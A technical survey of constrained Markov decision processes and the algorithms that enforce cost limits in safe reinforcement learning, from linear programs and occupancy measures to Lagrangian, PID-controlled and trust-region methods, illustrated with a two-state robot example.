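# Constrained Markov decision processes in safe reinforcement learning

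## Stating a safety requirement as a constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. The decision maker tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping one or more costs, counted separately from the reward, within limits. Operations researchers and control engineers developed most of the theory between about 1970 and 2000, many of them for use with queues and communication networks. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning study how to keep machines that learn by trial and error from doing damage. They adopted the CMDP as their usual way of stating a safety requirement, and in 2019 a group at OpenAI proposed making it the standard one.

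### States, actions, policies and returns

A CMDP extends an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). At each step of an MDP, the system is in some state and an agent, which can be a person or software, picks an action. The agent then receives a numerical reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, gives the example of someone selling a house. One offer arrives each week, a rejected offer is gone for good, and every week without a sale costs money for upkeep. The state is the current offer, the actions are to accept or reject it, and the seller wants to know which offers to accept.

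The answer is a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The return of a run is its total reward. Because a run may have no fixed end, theorists usually discount the return, multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.8, a reward five steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, averaged over chance outcomes.

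A designer who knows the transition probabilities can compute the best policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know them and has to find a good policy from the states and rewards it observes as it acts.

### Adding a cost and a limit

A designer could put a safety concern into the reward itself, by subtracting points for each accident. That means deciding in advance how many units of useful work an accident is worth, and a wrong guess produces a reckless agent or a useless one. A CMDP asks the designer for a different number, namely how much of the unwanted thing is tolerable. It adds to the MDP a cost function C, which assigns a cost to each step, and a cost limit d. The problem becomes:

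maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_C(π) is the expected discounted total cost under policy π, defined as J(π) is for the reward. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) define a constrained Markov decision process in the form now usual in reinforcement learning. They allow several cost functions, each with its own limit, and call a policy feasible if it satisfies every limit.

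Constrained MDPs long predate their use in machine learning. Linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear equations and inequalities, entered the theory of MDPs in 1960. Derman's 1970 book used it to handle extra constraints, provided that every policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, removed this condition with an iterative algorithm. Kallenberg then reduced the general case to one linear program and remarked that, as far as he knew, no other technique could solve problems with additional constraints. Two years later, Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, solved the single-constraint case by penalising cost with a multiplier, which many later algorithms learn.

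The standard reference is Eitan Altman's monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which is motivated by the problem of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. Altman's survey chapter *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* explains why these objectives arose together. Every call in the old telephone network needed the same resources and the same quality, but a network that carries voice, video and data at once has to meet different bounds on delay, loss and throughput for each. Under some network standards, these bounds are part of a contract with the user. Because the operator already has limits to meet, it doesn't need to decide how many late packets are as bad as one lost packet.

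For models with finitely many states, Altman characterises everything policies can achieve and identifies simple classes of policies that always contain an optimal one. He uses these results to derive a linear program and then its dual. The second part of the book extends the results to infinite state and action spaces in two settings: when costs are bounded below, and when, roughly, the weight of the future shrinks at each step. The last part covers how optimal values and policies converge as the horizon or discount factor changes, and how to approximate a problem with infinitely many states by a finite program.

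### What the designer has to choose

The cost function determines which events the constraint limits and how it counts them, and events with no cost are unrestricted. A cost of 1 for every step in a bad state measures time spent there, while a cost of 1 on entering the state measures the number of incidents, however long each lasts. If one cost function covers both scratches and collisions, the agent may accept a collision in exchange for avoiding many scratches, at a rate set by their relative costs. Giving each its own cost function and limit prevents this trade.

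How costs are added up also matters. Borkar's *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes* lists the common criteria, including the total over a fixed number of steps, the discounted total, the total until the system leaves some region, and the long-run average. A fixed horizon weighs every step in an episode equally. Discounting gives more weight to earlier costs, with an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. A long-run average gives no weight to the beginning, so a burst of accidents in the first hour does not affect it. Beutler and Ross preferred averages for computers and communication systems, which perform a huge number of operations in a short time and quickly reach equilibrium. That reasoning looks much weaker for a robot that can break itself on the first day.

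Averages are also harder to handle mathematically. If different policies can trap the system in different groups of states, there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Kallenberg gives an algorithm for finding the time-varying policy needed in that case, but calls it unattractive for practical problems. Constraints that use different discount factors cause a separate difficulty, because checking whether any policy meets the limits can then be NP-hard. Feinberg proved this in 2000, and Szepesvári (2020) reviews the result in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

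The limit must be in the units of the chosen criterion. With γ = 0.8, a cost of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted total of 5, so a limit of 0.5 on the total is equivalent to a limit of 0.1 on the discounted share of time. If costs are never negative, a limit of zero forbids the event outright. Any higher limit constrains only the expected cost, so single runs may exceed it.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

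At first sight the problem does not look linear, since changing the action in one state changes how often the agent visits all the others. The way round this is to optimise over visits instead of over policies. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each pair of state and action:

x(s,a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γ^t × P(state s and action a at step t)

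The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Multiplying each share by the reward for that pair and adding the results gives (1 − γ)J(π), and the same sum with costs gives (1 − γ)J_C(π). Both sums are linear in x.

Not every set of shares is possible, because an agent can only be where it started or where some earlier action took it. The flow constraints express this, with one equation for each state s′:

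sum over a of x(s′,a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ × the sum over all (s,a) of P(s′|s,a) x(s,a)

On the left is the share of time in s′. On the right, μ(s′) is the probability of starting there, and the second term is the discounted inflow from every pair that can lead there. Non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations always belong to some policy, and division recovers it: the probability of action a in state s is x(s,a) divided by the total share of state s. (In a state that the agent never visits, any action will do.)

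Szepesvári goes through the proof, following Altman's book. The shares of any policy, including one that depends on the whole history, satisfy the flow constraints. Dividing them as above yields a memoryless policy with the same shares, and therefore the same return and cost. So the designer needs to consider only memoryless policies, and the CMDP becomes a linear program with one unknown per state-action pair, one equation per state and one inequality per limit.

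Dynamic programming, the usual method for ordinary MDPs, is harder to apply here. It finds the best action in each state from the value of the states that follow, but under a limit on the total, whether the policy can take a risky action in one state depends on how much risk it takes elsewhere.

### A robot that can stop

Suppose a robot is either Working or Stopped. It starts Working, and the discount factor is 0.8. While Working, it can go fast, which earns a reward of 10 and leaves it Stopped at the next step with probability 0.25, or go slowly, which earns a reward of 4 and keeps it Working. A Stopped step earns no reward, incurs a cost of 1 and returns the robot to Working. The designer requires the discounted share of time spent Stopped to be at most 0.1.

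There are three unknowns: f for the share of time spent working fast, w for working slowly and z for Stopped. The robot never starts Stopped and can only get there by working fast, so the flow constraint for Stopped is z = 0.8 × 0.25 × f = 0.2f. The constraint for Working is f + w = 0.2 + 0.8(0.75f + w + z), and putting in z = 0.2f reduces it to 1.2f + w = 1, which is the same as requiring the three shares to add up to 1. The reward per step is then

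10f + 4w = 10f + 4(1 − 1.2f) = 4 + 5.2f

Reward rises with f, so the best policy makes f as large as the limit allows. Since 0.2f may not exceed 0.1, f = 0.5, which leaves w = 0.4 and z = 0.1. The robot spends 0.9 of its discounted time Working and 0.5 working fast, so while Working it goes fast with probability 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. It earns 6.6 per step, or a discounted total of 33.

| Policy while Working | Share fast | Share slow | Share Stopped (cost) | Reward per step |
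|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.833 | 0 | 0.167 | 8.33 |
| Always slow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Fast with probability 5/9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6.6 |

Raising the limit by 0.01 would add 0.26 to the reward per step, until the limit reaches 0.167 and no longer binds.

Over the long run, this policy leaves the robot Stopped for more than 0.1 of the time. A Working robot stops with probability 5/36 at each step, and its long-run share of time Stopped is 5/41, about 12.2%. The discounted figure is lower because the robot starts out Working and early steps carry the most weight. If the designer had put the same limit of 0.1 on the long-run average, the program would have returned a probability of 4/9 for fast work and a reward of 6.0.

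Whether any policy can meet the limit also depends on the starting state. A robot that begins in Stopped spends 0.2 of its discounted time there on the first step alone, so no policy can meet the limit. Unlike an ordinary MDP, a CMDP may have no single policy that is optimal from every starting state.

### Why the best policy tosses a coin

The robot has only two deterministic policies. Always fast breaks the limit and always slow earns 4, so requiring a deterministic policy would give up 2.6 of the 6.6 available. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy. Its possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at some corner. A cost limit cuts through the polytope and creates new corners along the cut. For the robot, the polytope is a line segment from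 always slow to always fast, and the limit cuts it partway along. The optimum is at the cut, which only a mixture of the two policies can reach.

Little randomness is needed. Ross (1989) proved in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that, for average costs, K limits never require randomising in more than K states. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) obtained a matching result for discounted costs in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, even with countably many states.

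Another way to randomise is to choose among deterministic policies once, at the start. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) showed for a broad class of total-cost problems that mixing at most J + 1 deterministic policies is enough for J limits. The robot could work fast forever with probability 0.6 or slowly forever with probability 0.4. The shares are again 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the linear program does not distinguish this scheme from the 5/9 policy. An owner would notice the difference, because three robots in five would run at an expected cost of 0.167, well over the limit, and the other two would never stop.

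Some designers will not accept either kind of randomization. Szepesvári notes that random choices are hard to explain or account for afterwards, for instance in a self-driving car. Finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard in general. Feinberg's proof turns a graph into an MDP, with vertices as states, edges as actions and a reward of 1 for each departure from one chosen vertex. A deterministic policy that visits each of the N vertices once before returning to the chosen one has a return of exactly 1/(1 − γ^N), and no other deterministic policy has that return. Checking feasibility under two limits that force the return to equal this value is therefore as hard as finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a classic NP-complete problem. For average costs with a single limit, Ross showed that rotating between actions on a fixed schedule does as well as randomizing.

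### Unknown dynamics and large state spaces

The linear program requires every transition probability, and these are often unknown. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a transmitter that has to limit its average power use when the reliability of its channels is unknown. It cannot compute the average power use or queue length of any policy, so it has to learn by transmitting data.

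We now know fairly well how much data this learning takes for small problems. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) consider episodes of H steps with S states, A actions and one limit. The learner knows the rewards and costs, which lie between 0 and 1 per step, but not the transition probabilities. Their algorithm estimates these from counts, updates the estimates only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and solves the estimated CMDP using values that are more optimistic where data are scarce.

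If the final policy may fall short of the best feasible return by up to ε and exceed the limit by up to ε, the algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the known lower bound for unconstrained MDPs, so adding the limit does not increase the order of the number of episodes needed.

Learning a policy that does not exceed the limit at all takes on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes. Here ζ, the Slater constant, is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. To ensure compliance, the algorithm tightens the limit by ζε/(2H). Replacing ε in the first formula with a margin of that size gives the second. With episodes of 100 steps and a gap of 10, strict compliance takes roughly 100 times as many episodes as the first formula gives, and with a gap of 1 it takes roughly 10,000 times as many. The second formula also matches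 a lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

The guarantee applies to the final policy. During learning, single episodes can exceed the limit, and the measure of violation that Liu and colleagues bound lets episodes below the limit offset those above it. Their algorithm also returns a mixture of all the policies it used along the way, which meets the limit on average, just like the robot that tosses its coin before starting.

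Size is the harder obstacle. Both the linear program and the episode counts grow with the number of states, and a machine with 20 on/off sensors already has more than a million. The structure of a problem sometimes helps. In *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, Altman (1994) found that a queueing problem can be easier with infinitely many states than with a large finite number, and used the infinite solution to build nearly optimal policies for the finite case. This approach does not work for a robot with cameras and continuously moving joints. For large state spaces, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the policy has to generalise to states it has not seen, and in practice it is usually a neural network. Engineers cannot write down the network's occupancy measure and can only estimate J and J_C from samples by running it. Neither quantity is linear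 in the network's weights. The linear program therefore no longer applies, and the training algorithm has to limit the cost by other means.

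## Enforcing the limit with a learned penalty

A designer who cannot solve the linear program can still train a neural network on a modified reward. At each step the agent receives r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost and λ is a penalty weight, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise the total. The designer must then find a λ that brings the expected cost down to the limit without giving up more reward than necessary.

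### Penalties chosen by hand

The simplest approach is to use a fixed penalty coefficient. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried coefficients of 1, 5 and 50 on a task called Ant-Circle. A simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but incurs a cost when it is outside a safe region narrower than the circle. With a coefficient of 1, the robot maximised its reward and incurred very large costs. With a coefficient of 5, it minimised its cost and never learned to earn any reward.

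A penalty weight that works for one robot may also fail for another. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) penalized six simulated robots for the torque they applied to their motors, with a limit of 25% on the average. With a fixed penalty weight of 0.1, HalfCheetah earned no reward, Ant kept most of its reward, and Humanoid still exceeded the limit. Tessler and colleagues add that returns grow during training, so a weight that would suit a trained agent can outweigh the reward early in training. The agent then learns to avoid the penalty and gets stuck there, which may be what happened on Ant-Circle.

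### The Lagrangian and the multiplier update

The alternative is to learn the price. The Lagrangian turns the limit into a term of the objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The bracketed term is the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit. It is zero or negative for a feasible policy, so L is at least J. The largest value of L over all policies, written D(λ), is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible return for every multiplier λ ≥ 0. The smallest D(λ) gives the tightest of these bounds.

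Finding the policy that attains D(λ) is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, because the remaining term λd is the same for every policy. Finding the best price is easy by comparison. D is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ, so it is convex, and it has only one variable per limit, however many weights the network has. Its slope is d − J_C, where J_C is the cost of the best policy at that price. A downhill step of size η gives the multiplier update:

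λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The penalty weight λ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it. It cannot go below zero, because a negative weight would reward the agent for incurring costs. A primal-dual method alternates between updating λ and improving the policy on the penalized reward r − λc.

For the two-state robot, always working fast has a reward of 8.33 and a cost of 0.167 per step. A multiplier of λ = 26 turns that cost into a penalty of 4.33, which leaves 4, the same as always working slowly. Below 26, the best response is always fast and D(λ) = 8.33 − 0.067λ, while above 26 it is always slow and D(λ) = 4 + 0.1λ. The minimum of D(λ) is therefore 6.6, at λ = 26, which equals the reward from the linear program. This multiplier is also the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is relaxed, which is why raising the limit by 0.01 added 0.26 to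 the reward.

### When the bound is exact

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest D(λ) and the best feasible return. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). This is not obvious, because J is not a concave function of the policy. The proof uses occupancy measures. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose return and cost are the averages of theirs. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit, which together with Slater's condition makes the gap zero.

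The averaging step needs policies that can randomise. If the robot's policy has to be deterministic, the 2.6 of reward it loses is a duality gap, since the lowest D(λ) is still 6.6. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that the gap is zero for deterministic policies in continuous spaces where no single state has positive probability. Roughly speaking, the agent can act differently in neighbouring states there instead of randomising. A gap can also arise when the limit has to hold under a range of possible transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap disappears only when the range shrinks to a point. Problems with several agents can have a positive gap too, according to *A Distributed Primal-Dual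 Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024).

A weaker result holds for neural networks. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the lowest D(λ) falls short of the true optimum by at most a constant times ε. The constant grows with the multiplier and as the discount factor approaches 1. Paternain and colleagues also prove that repeated multiplier updates bring D(λ) into a neighbourhood of the optimum, provided that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed margin of the best response to every value of the multiplier. Nobody can check this condition for a large network. They also concede that commonly used networks do not approximate arbitrary distributions, since most output only a mean and perhaps a variance. For example, such a network cannot represent a policy that swerves left half the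 time and right half the time without sometimes driving straight ahead.

Their experiment shows the effect of both approximations. An agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap fell almost to zero with exact best responses and shrank more slowly with a single policy-gradient step per round. Forcing the agent to treat blocks of neighbouring cells alike widened the gap, and with very large blocks the agent never learned a successful policy.

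### A price that never settles

A zero gap means that the best price reveals the best return. It does not follow that the best price reveals the best policy. Suppose that the two-state robot starts with a multiplier of 24.5 and a step size of 30, and switches to an exact best response in every round. Working fast exceeds the limit by 0.067 and raises the multiplier by 2, and working slowly lowers it by 3:

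| Round | λ | Best response | Cost | Reward | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | Fast | 0.167 | 8.33 | 26.5 |
| 2 | 26.5 | Slow | 0 | 4 | 23.5 |
| 3 | 23.5 | Fast | 0.167 | 8.33 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 25.5 | Fast | 0.167 | 8.33 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 27.5 | Slow | 0 | 4 | 24.5 |

The sixth round repeats the first. Over the cycle, the average cost of 0.1 and average reward of 6.6 match the optimal policy, but in every round the robot either breaks the limit or gives up 2.6 of reward. A smaller step keeps the multiplier closer to 26 but doesn't fix this problem. Starting at exactly 26 doesn't help either, because every policy then has the same penalized reward, including the optimal one, which works fast with probability 5/9.

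Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the difficulty is general. In their example, an agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at every step is optimal. If the agent instead receives a reward of 1 at the base and a weighted reward at each site, no choice of weights singles out a policy that meets these requirements. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base and too little at one or both sites. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, it stays at that site forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward. Such cases should be common, because some deterministic policy is always optimal for a weighted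 reward, but often none is optimal under a cost limit.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep updating the multiplier after training. The policy takes both the state and the multiplier as input, and the agent trains on many values of the multiplier, learning a best response to each. Once deployed, the agent updates the multiplier from the costs it observes and switches behaviour accordingly. The multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. For long-run averages, the researchers prove that such an agent meets its limits with probability one and that its reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to η. In a simulation where the agent had to monitor four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

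This suits requirements where the agent can make up for a shortfall later. It seems less suitable for preventing collisions, because the agent still spends extended periods following a policy that breaks the limit, and driving carefully afterwards does not undo the damage.

One can also combine the cycle into a single policy by averaging its occupancy measures, which gives the correct probability of working fast, 5/9. Averaging the action probabilities gives 0.6, because the robot works fast in three rounds out of five, and that policy has a cost of 0.107, slightly over the limit. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) averages occupancy measures and tightens the limit slightly during learning. For finite CMDPs with a simulator that can sample from any state and action, its final policy does not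 exceed the limit, and the number of samples grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier method. With neural networks, averaging the weights does not average the behaviour, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call storing every past network impractical.

A third approach changes the update so that the last policy is close to optimal. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proposes two methods that do this. In its experiment, an ordinary primal-dual method oscillated and ended on a policy that violated the constraint, while both new methods settled near the optimum.

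### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), developed by Tessler and colleagues, adapts the primal-dual method to actor-critic learning, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts the return. RCPO trains both on the penalised reward r − λc. The critic changes fastest, the actor more slowly and the multiplier λ slowest. The convergence proof relies on this separation, which allows the policy and λ to be treated as constant when analysing the critic, and λ to be treated as constant when analysing the actor.

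A critic learns by relating the value of each state to the value of the next, which works for discounted sums but not for some constraints, such as those on average torque. RCPO therefore trains the critic with a discounted version of the cost as a guide, and updates the multiplier from the true constraint, measured over whole episodes.

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges with probability one to a feasible policy, assuming that every local minimum of the discounted cost is feasible under the true constraint. An agent that only reduced its cost would then never get stuck above the limit. For a torque cost, they argue that a robot applying no torque is feasible, so the assumption holds if gradient descent can reach that policy from any starting point. There is little reason to expect this for a collision cost and a large network. If the assumption fails, the algorithm may settle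 on an infeasible policy. The theorem also gives no guarantee about how much reward the feasible policy earns.

The torque experiments used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard policy-gradient algorithm, with a million training steps per run:

| Robot | No penalty: torque, reward | Fixed price 0.1: torque, reward | RCPO: torque, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24%, 72.7 |
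| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

RCPO kept torque near or below 25% on all six robots without any tuning of the penalty multiplier, which no fixed multiplier did. It still ended slightly over the limit on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Its worst result was on Walker2d, where the unpenalised agent met the limit with more than five times the reward, so the right multiplier was zero. A multiplier that rises early in training, while the policy still performs poorly, can lead the agent to settle permanently on a poor gait, though the experiment does not establish that this happened. On Ant, RCPO used much less torque than the limit allowed.

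### PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian

The versions that most later papers compare against are PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. TRPO is trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits the popularity of the PPO version partly to Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One round of training works as follows:

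1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records the reward and cost of every step.
2. The algorithm compares the average episode cost with the limit and updates λ.
3. One critic estimates the reward advantage A_R of each action, meaning how much more reward it brings than the policy's average in that state. A second critic estimates the cost advantage A_C in the same way.
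4. The algorithm combines them into (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
5. It makes actions with a high combined advantage more likely, using the ordinary PPO or TRPO update.

TRPO looks for the best step inside a trust region, which bounds the average divergence between the old and new policies. PPO gets a similar effect with less computation by clipping its objective, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value.

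Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain two of these details. RCPO's single critic predicts r − λc, so its predictions go out of date whenever λ changes, a problem that separate critics avoid because they do not depend on λ. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from producing huge updates. At λ = 26, for example, the reward gets 1/27 of the weight and the cost gets 26/27.

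Achiam and colleagues had already tested what amounts to TRPO-Lagrangian in 2017. It usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. On Ant-Circle, the cost stayed near the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but substantially reduced its reward. Achiam and colleagues doubt that this would work in general, because the multiplier falls during training and the agent can still learn a new skill afterwards that raises the cost.

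### Oscillation and PID control

The multiplier update is a form of integral control, which acts on accumulated error. Apart from the cut-off at zero, λ is proportional to the sum of all past excesses over the limit. Integral controllers tend to overshoot. The multiplier keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. The large multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit, and it begins to fall only once the cost is below the limit. This implies that the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter-cycle, which Stooke and colleagues found in their own training curves. The convergence proofs require the multiplier to change slowly, which makes training less safe.

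Their solution is the standard industrial one, a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I × I + K_D × max(0, J_C − previous J_C))

I is the accumulated excess, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess and falls as soon as the cost does. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still under the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update. The integral term is necessary because without it a steady excess could persist.

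In the two-state robot, no setting of these gains would stop the cycle, because an exact best response is always fast or always slow at any penalty other than 26. A neural network moves towards its best response in small steps, so it passes through mixed policies, and a good controller can keep it there.

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and tested it in Safety Gym. On a button-pressing task with a four-legged robot, proportional control removed the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Raising K_I alone also removed them but lowered reward, because the multiplier swung between extremes and left the agent little chance to learn the task. Stooke and colleagues also varied K_I across several orders of magnitude in four environments, with four runs per setting. Below K_I = 0.1, proportional control reduced the total excess cost during training in all four environments.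 In another test, derivative control eliminated the initial overshoot.

The right multiplier also depends on the units of reward and cost. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the right multiplier 10 times larger, so gains tuned for one task may be wrong for another. Rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient made learning curves almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

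### Successors to PID

Researchers are still trying to reduce the multiplier's oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The method treats PID and the ordinary update as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a harder case, where a network outputs a separate multiplier for each state and these multipliers oscillate more than a single one does.

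Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the step-by-step update. In each round their method (SDLA) computes the multiplier afresh from the latest batch of runs, by minimising a smooth function of λ with a simple numerical search. The solution satisfies

λ = β(c + m − d), cut off at 0 and at a maximum

Here c is the average cost of the batch, and m is a weighted average cost that gives more weight to runs with a high penalised return. The constant β, 0.1 in the experiments, sets how strongly the multiplier responds. If every run costs 20 and the limit is 25, the multiplier is 0.1 × (20 + 20 − 25) = 1.5. Because the formula adds two cost averages before subtracting the limit, the penalty starts when costs reach about half the limit. The formula doesn't use costs from earlier batches, so it avoids the lag of integral control, but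 nothing in it drives the final cost exactly to the limit.

Yu and colleagues trained simulated running robots with a cost limit of 25 and measured how often the cost exceeded it throughout training. The share of updates that violated the limit fell from 38.7% with PPO-Lagrangian to 6.7% with SDLA on Ant, and from 41.7% to 13.0% on Walker2d. Final reward on Ant was nearly the same, at 3200 and 3206. The early threshold does not explain the whole reduction, since a variant with a threshold fixed at half the limit still violated the limit 24.8% of the time on Ant. SDLA's multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, so the improvement did not come from a steadier multiplier. The tests did not include a PID controller, which would have been a more demanding comparison.

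HASARD, a benchmark in which agents act on camera images, does include one. SDLA was the only method whose average cost met the budget in all 18 combinations of task and difficulty, and in each it earned the most reward of the methods that met the budget. However, the other methods' results came from archived runs, and on the easiest level of the Armament Burden task, SDLA oddly earned 19.46 while PPO with no constraint earned 9.68. A limit cannot raise the highest attainable reward, so some of SDLA's lead there must come from better learning of the task itself or from differences in the training set-up.

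The convergence proof for SDLA covers policies stored as tables and trained with a bonus for randomness. It requires β to be small enough that neither the policy nor the multiplier changes too much in response to the other. To converge to the exact optimum, β must also match a value that depends on the optimal multiplier, which is unknown at the start.

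## Enforcing the limit at every update, and choosing an algorithm

A primal-dual method increases the penalty on cost only after the cost has exceeded the limit. This may be acceptable in a simulator, where only the final policy matters, but a robot learning on a factory floor can do damage with any policy it tries. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to keep every policy during training from exceeding the limit by much. Before adopting a new policy, CPO predicts that policy's cost, and it considers only policies close enough to the current one for the prediction to be reasonably accurate.

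### Predicting the cost of the next policy

The agent has data from its current policy π and needs to know what a different policy π′ would cost. An exact formula exists:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A_C(s,a) over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there

Here A_C is the cost advantage under the old policy π. The agent can't compute this average because it is taken over the states that π′ visits, and the agent has not run π′. CPO uses the states that π visits instead.

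Achiam and colleagues show that the prediction is off by at most 2γεD/(1 − γ)². Here D is the average total variation distance between the two policies, which is half the summed absolute difference in their action probabilities, and ε is the largest magnitude, across all states, of the average cost advantage of π′. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) converts a per-step average into a total. The other arises because a different action now can change which states the agent visits for a long time afterwards. The same bound holds for reward.

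Suppose that the two-state robot always works slowly and is considering a new policy of working fast with probability 0.5. The new policy's predicted discounted total cost is 0.5, which equals the limit. Its true cost is 0.455, because the robot cannot work fast while it is Stopped. The bound allows for an error of 2, although no policy for this robot costs more than 0.833.

Even so, the prediction is good enough to find the optimum here. Without a trust region, the robot would move from always slow to a probability of 0.5 and then to 0.555, almost exactly the optimal 5/9. Exact best responses to a multiplier, by contrast, kept switching between the two extremes.

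### The CPO update

An update could add the error bound to the predicted cost and subtract it from the predicted reward. If the initial policy were feasible, the return would then never fall and no policy would break the limit. But when γ is close to 1, the bound is so large that the steps would be very small. CPO replaces the bound with TRPO's trust region, which limits the average KL divergence to δ.

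For a neural network, CPO also replaces the predicted reward and cost with straight-line approximations. If Δ is the change in the network's weights, each update solves

maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The vectors g and b are the gradients of predicted reward and cost, c is the current excess J_C − d, and the matrix H describes how strongly changes in the weights affect the policy. The solution has the form

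Δ = (1/κ) H⁻¹(g − λb)

where κ sets the length of the step and λ is the multiplier. TRPO-Lagrangian would move in the same direction at the same λ. The difference is that CPO solves for λ afresh at every update and carries nothing over from earlier rounds, so there is no accumulated multiplier to lag behind the cost. With one limit, the solution has a closed form.

Within the trust region, the predicted cost can change by at most √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b). If the current cost is below the limit by more than this amount, λ is zero and CPO takes an ordinary TRPO step. If the cost is above the limit by more than this amount, no feasible update exists. In between, CPO sets λ just high enough to keep the predicted cost within the limit.

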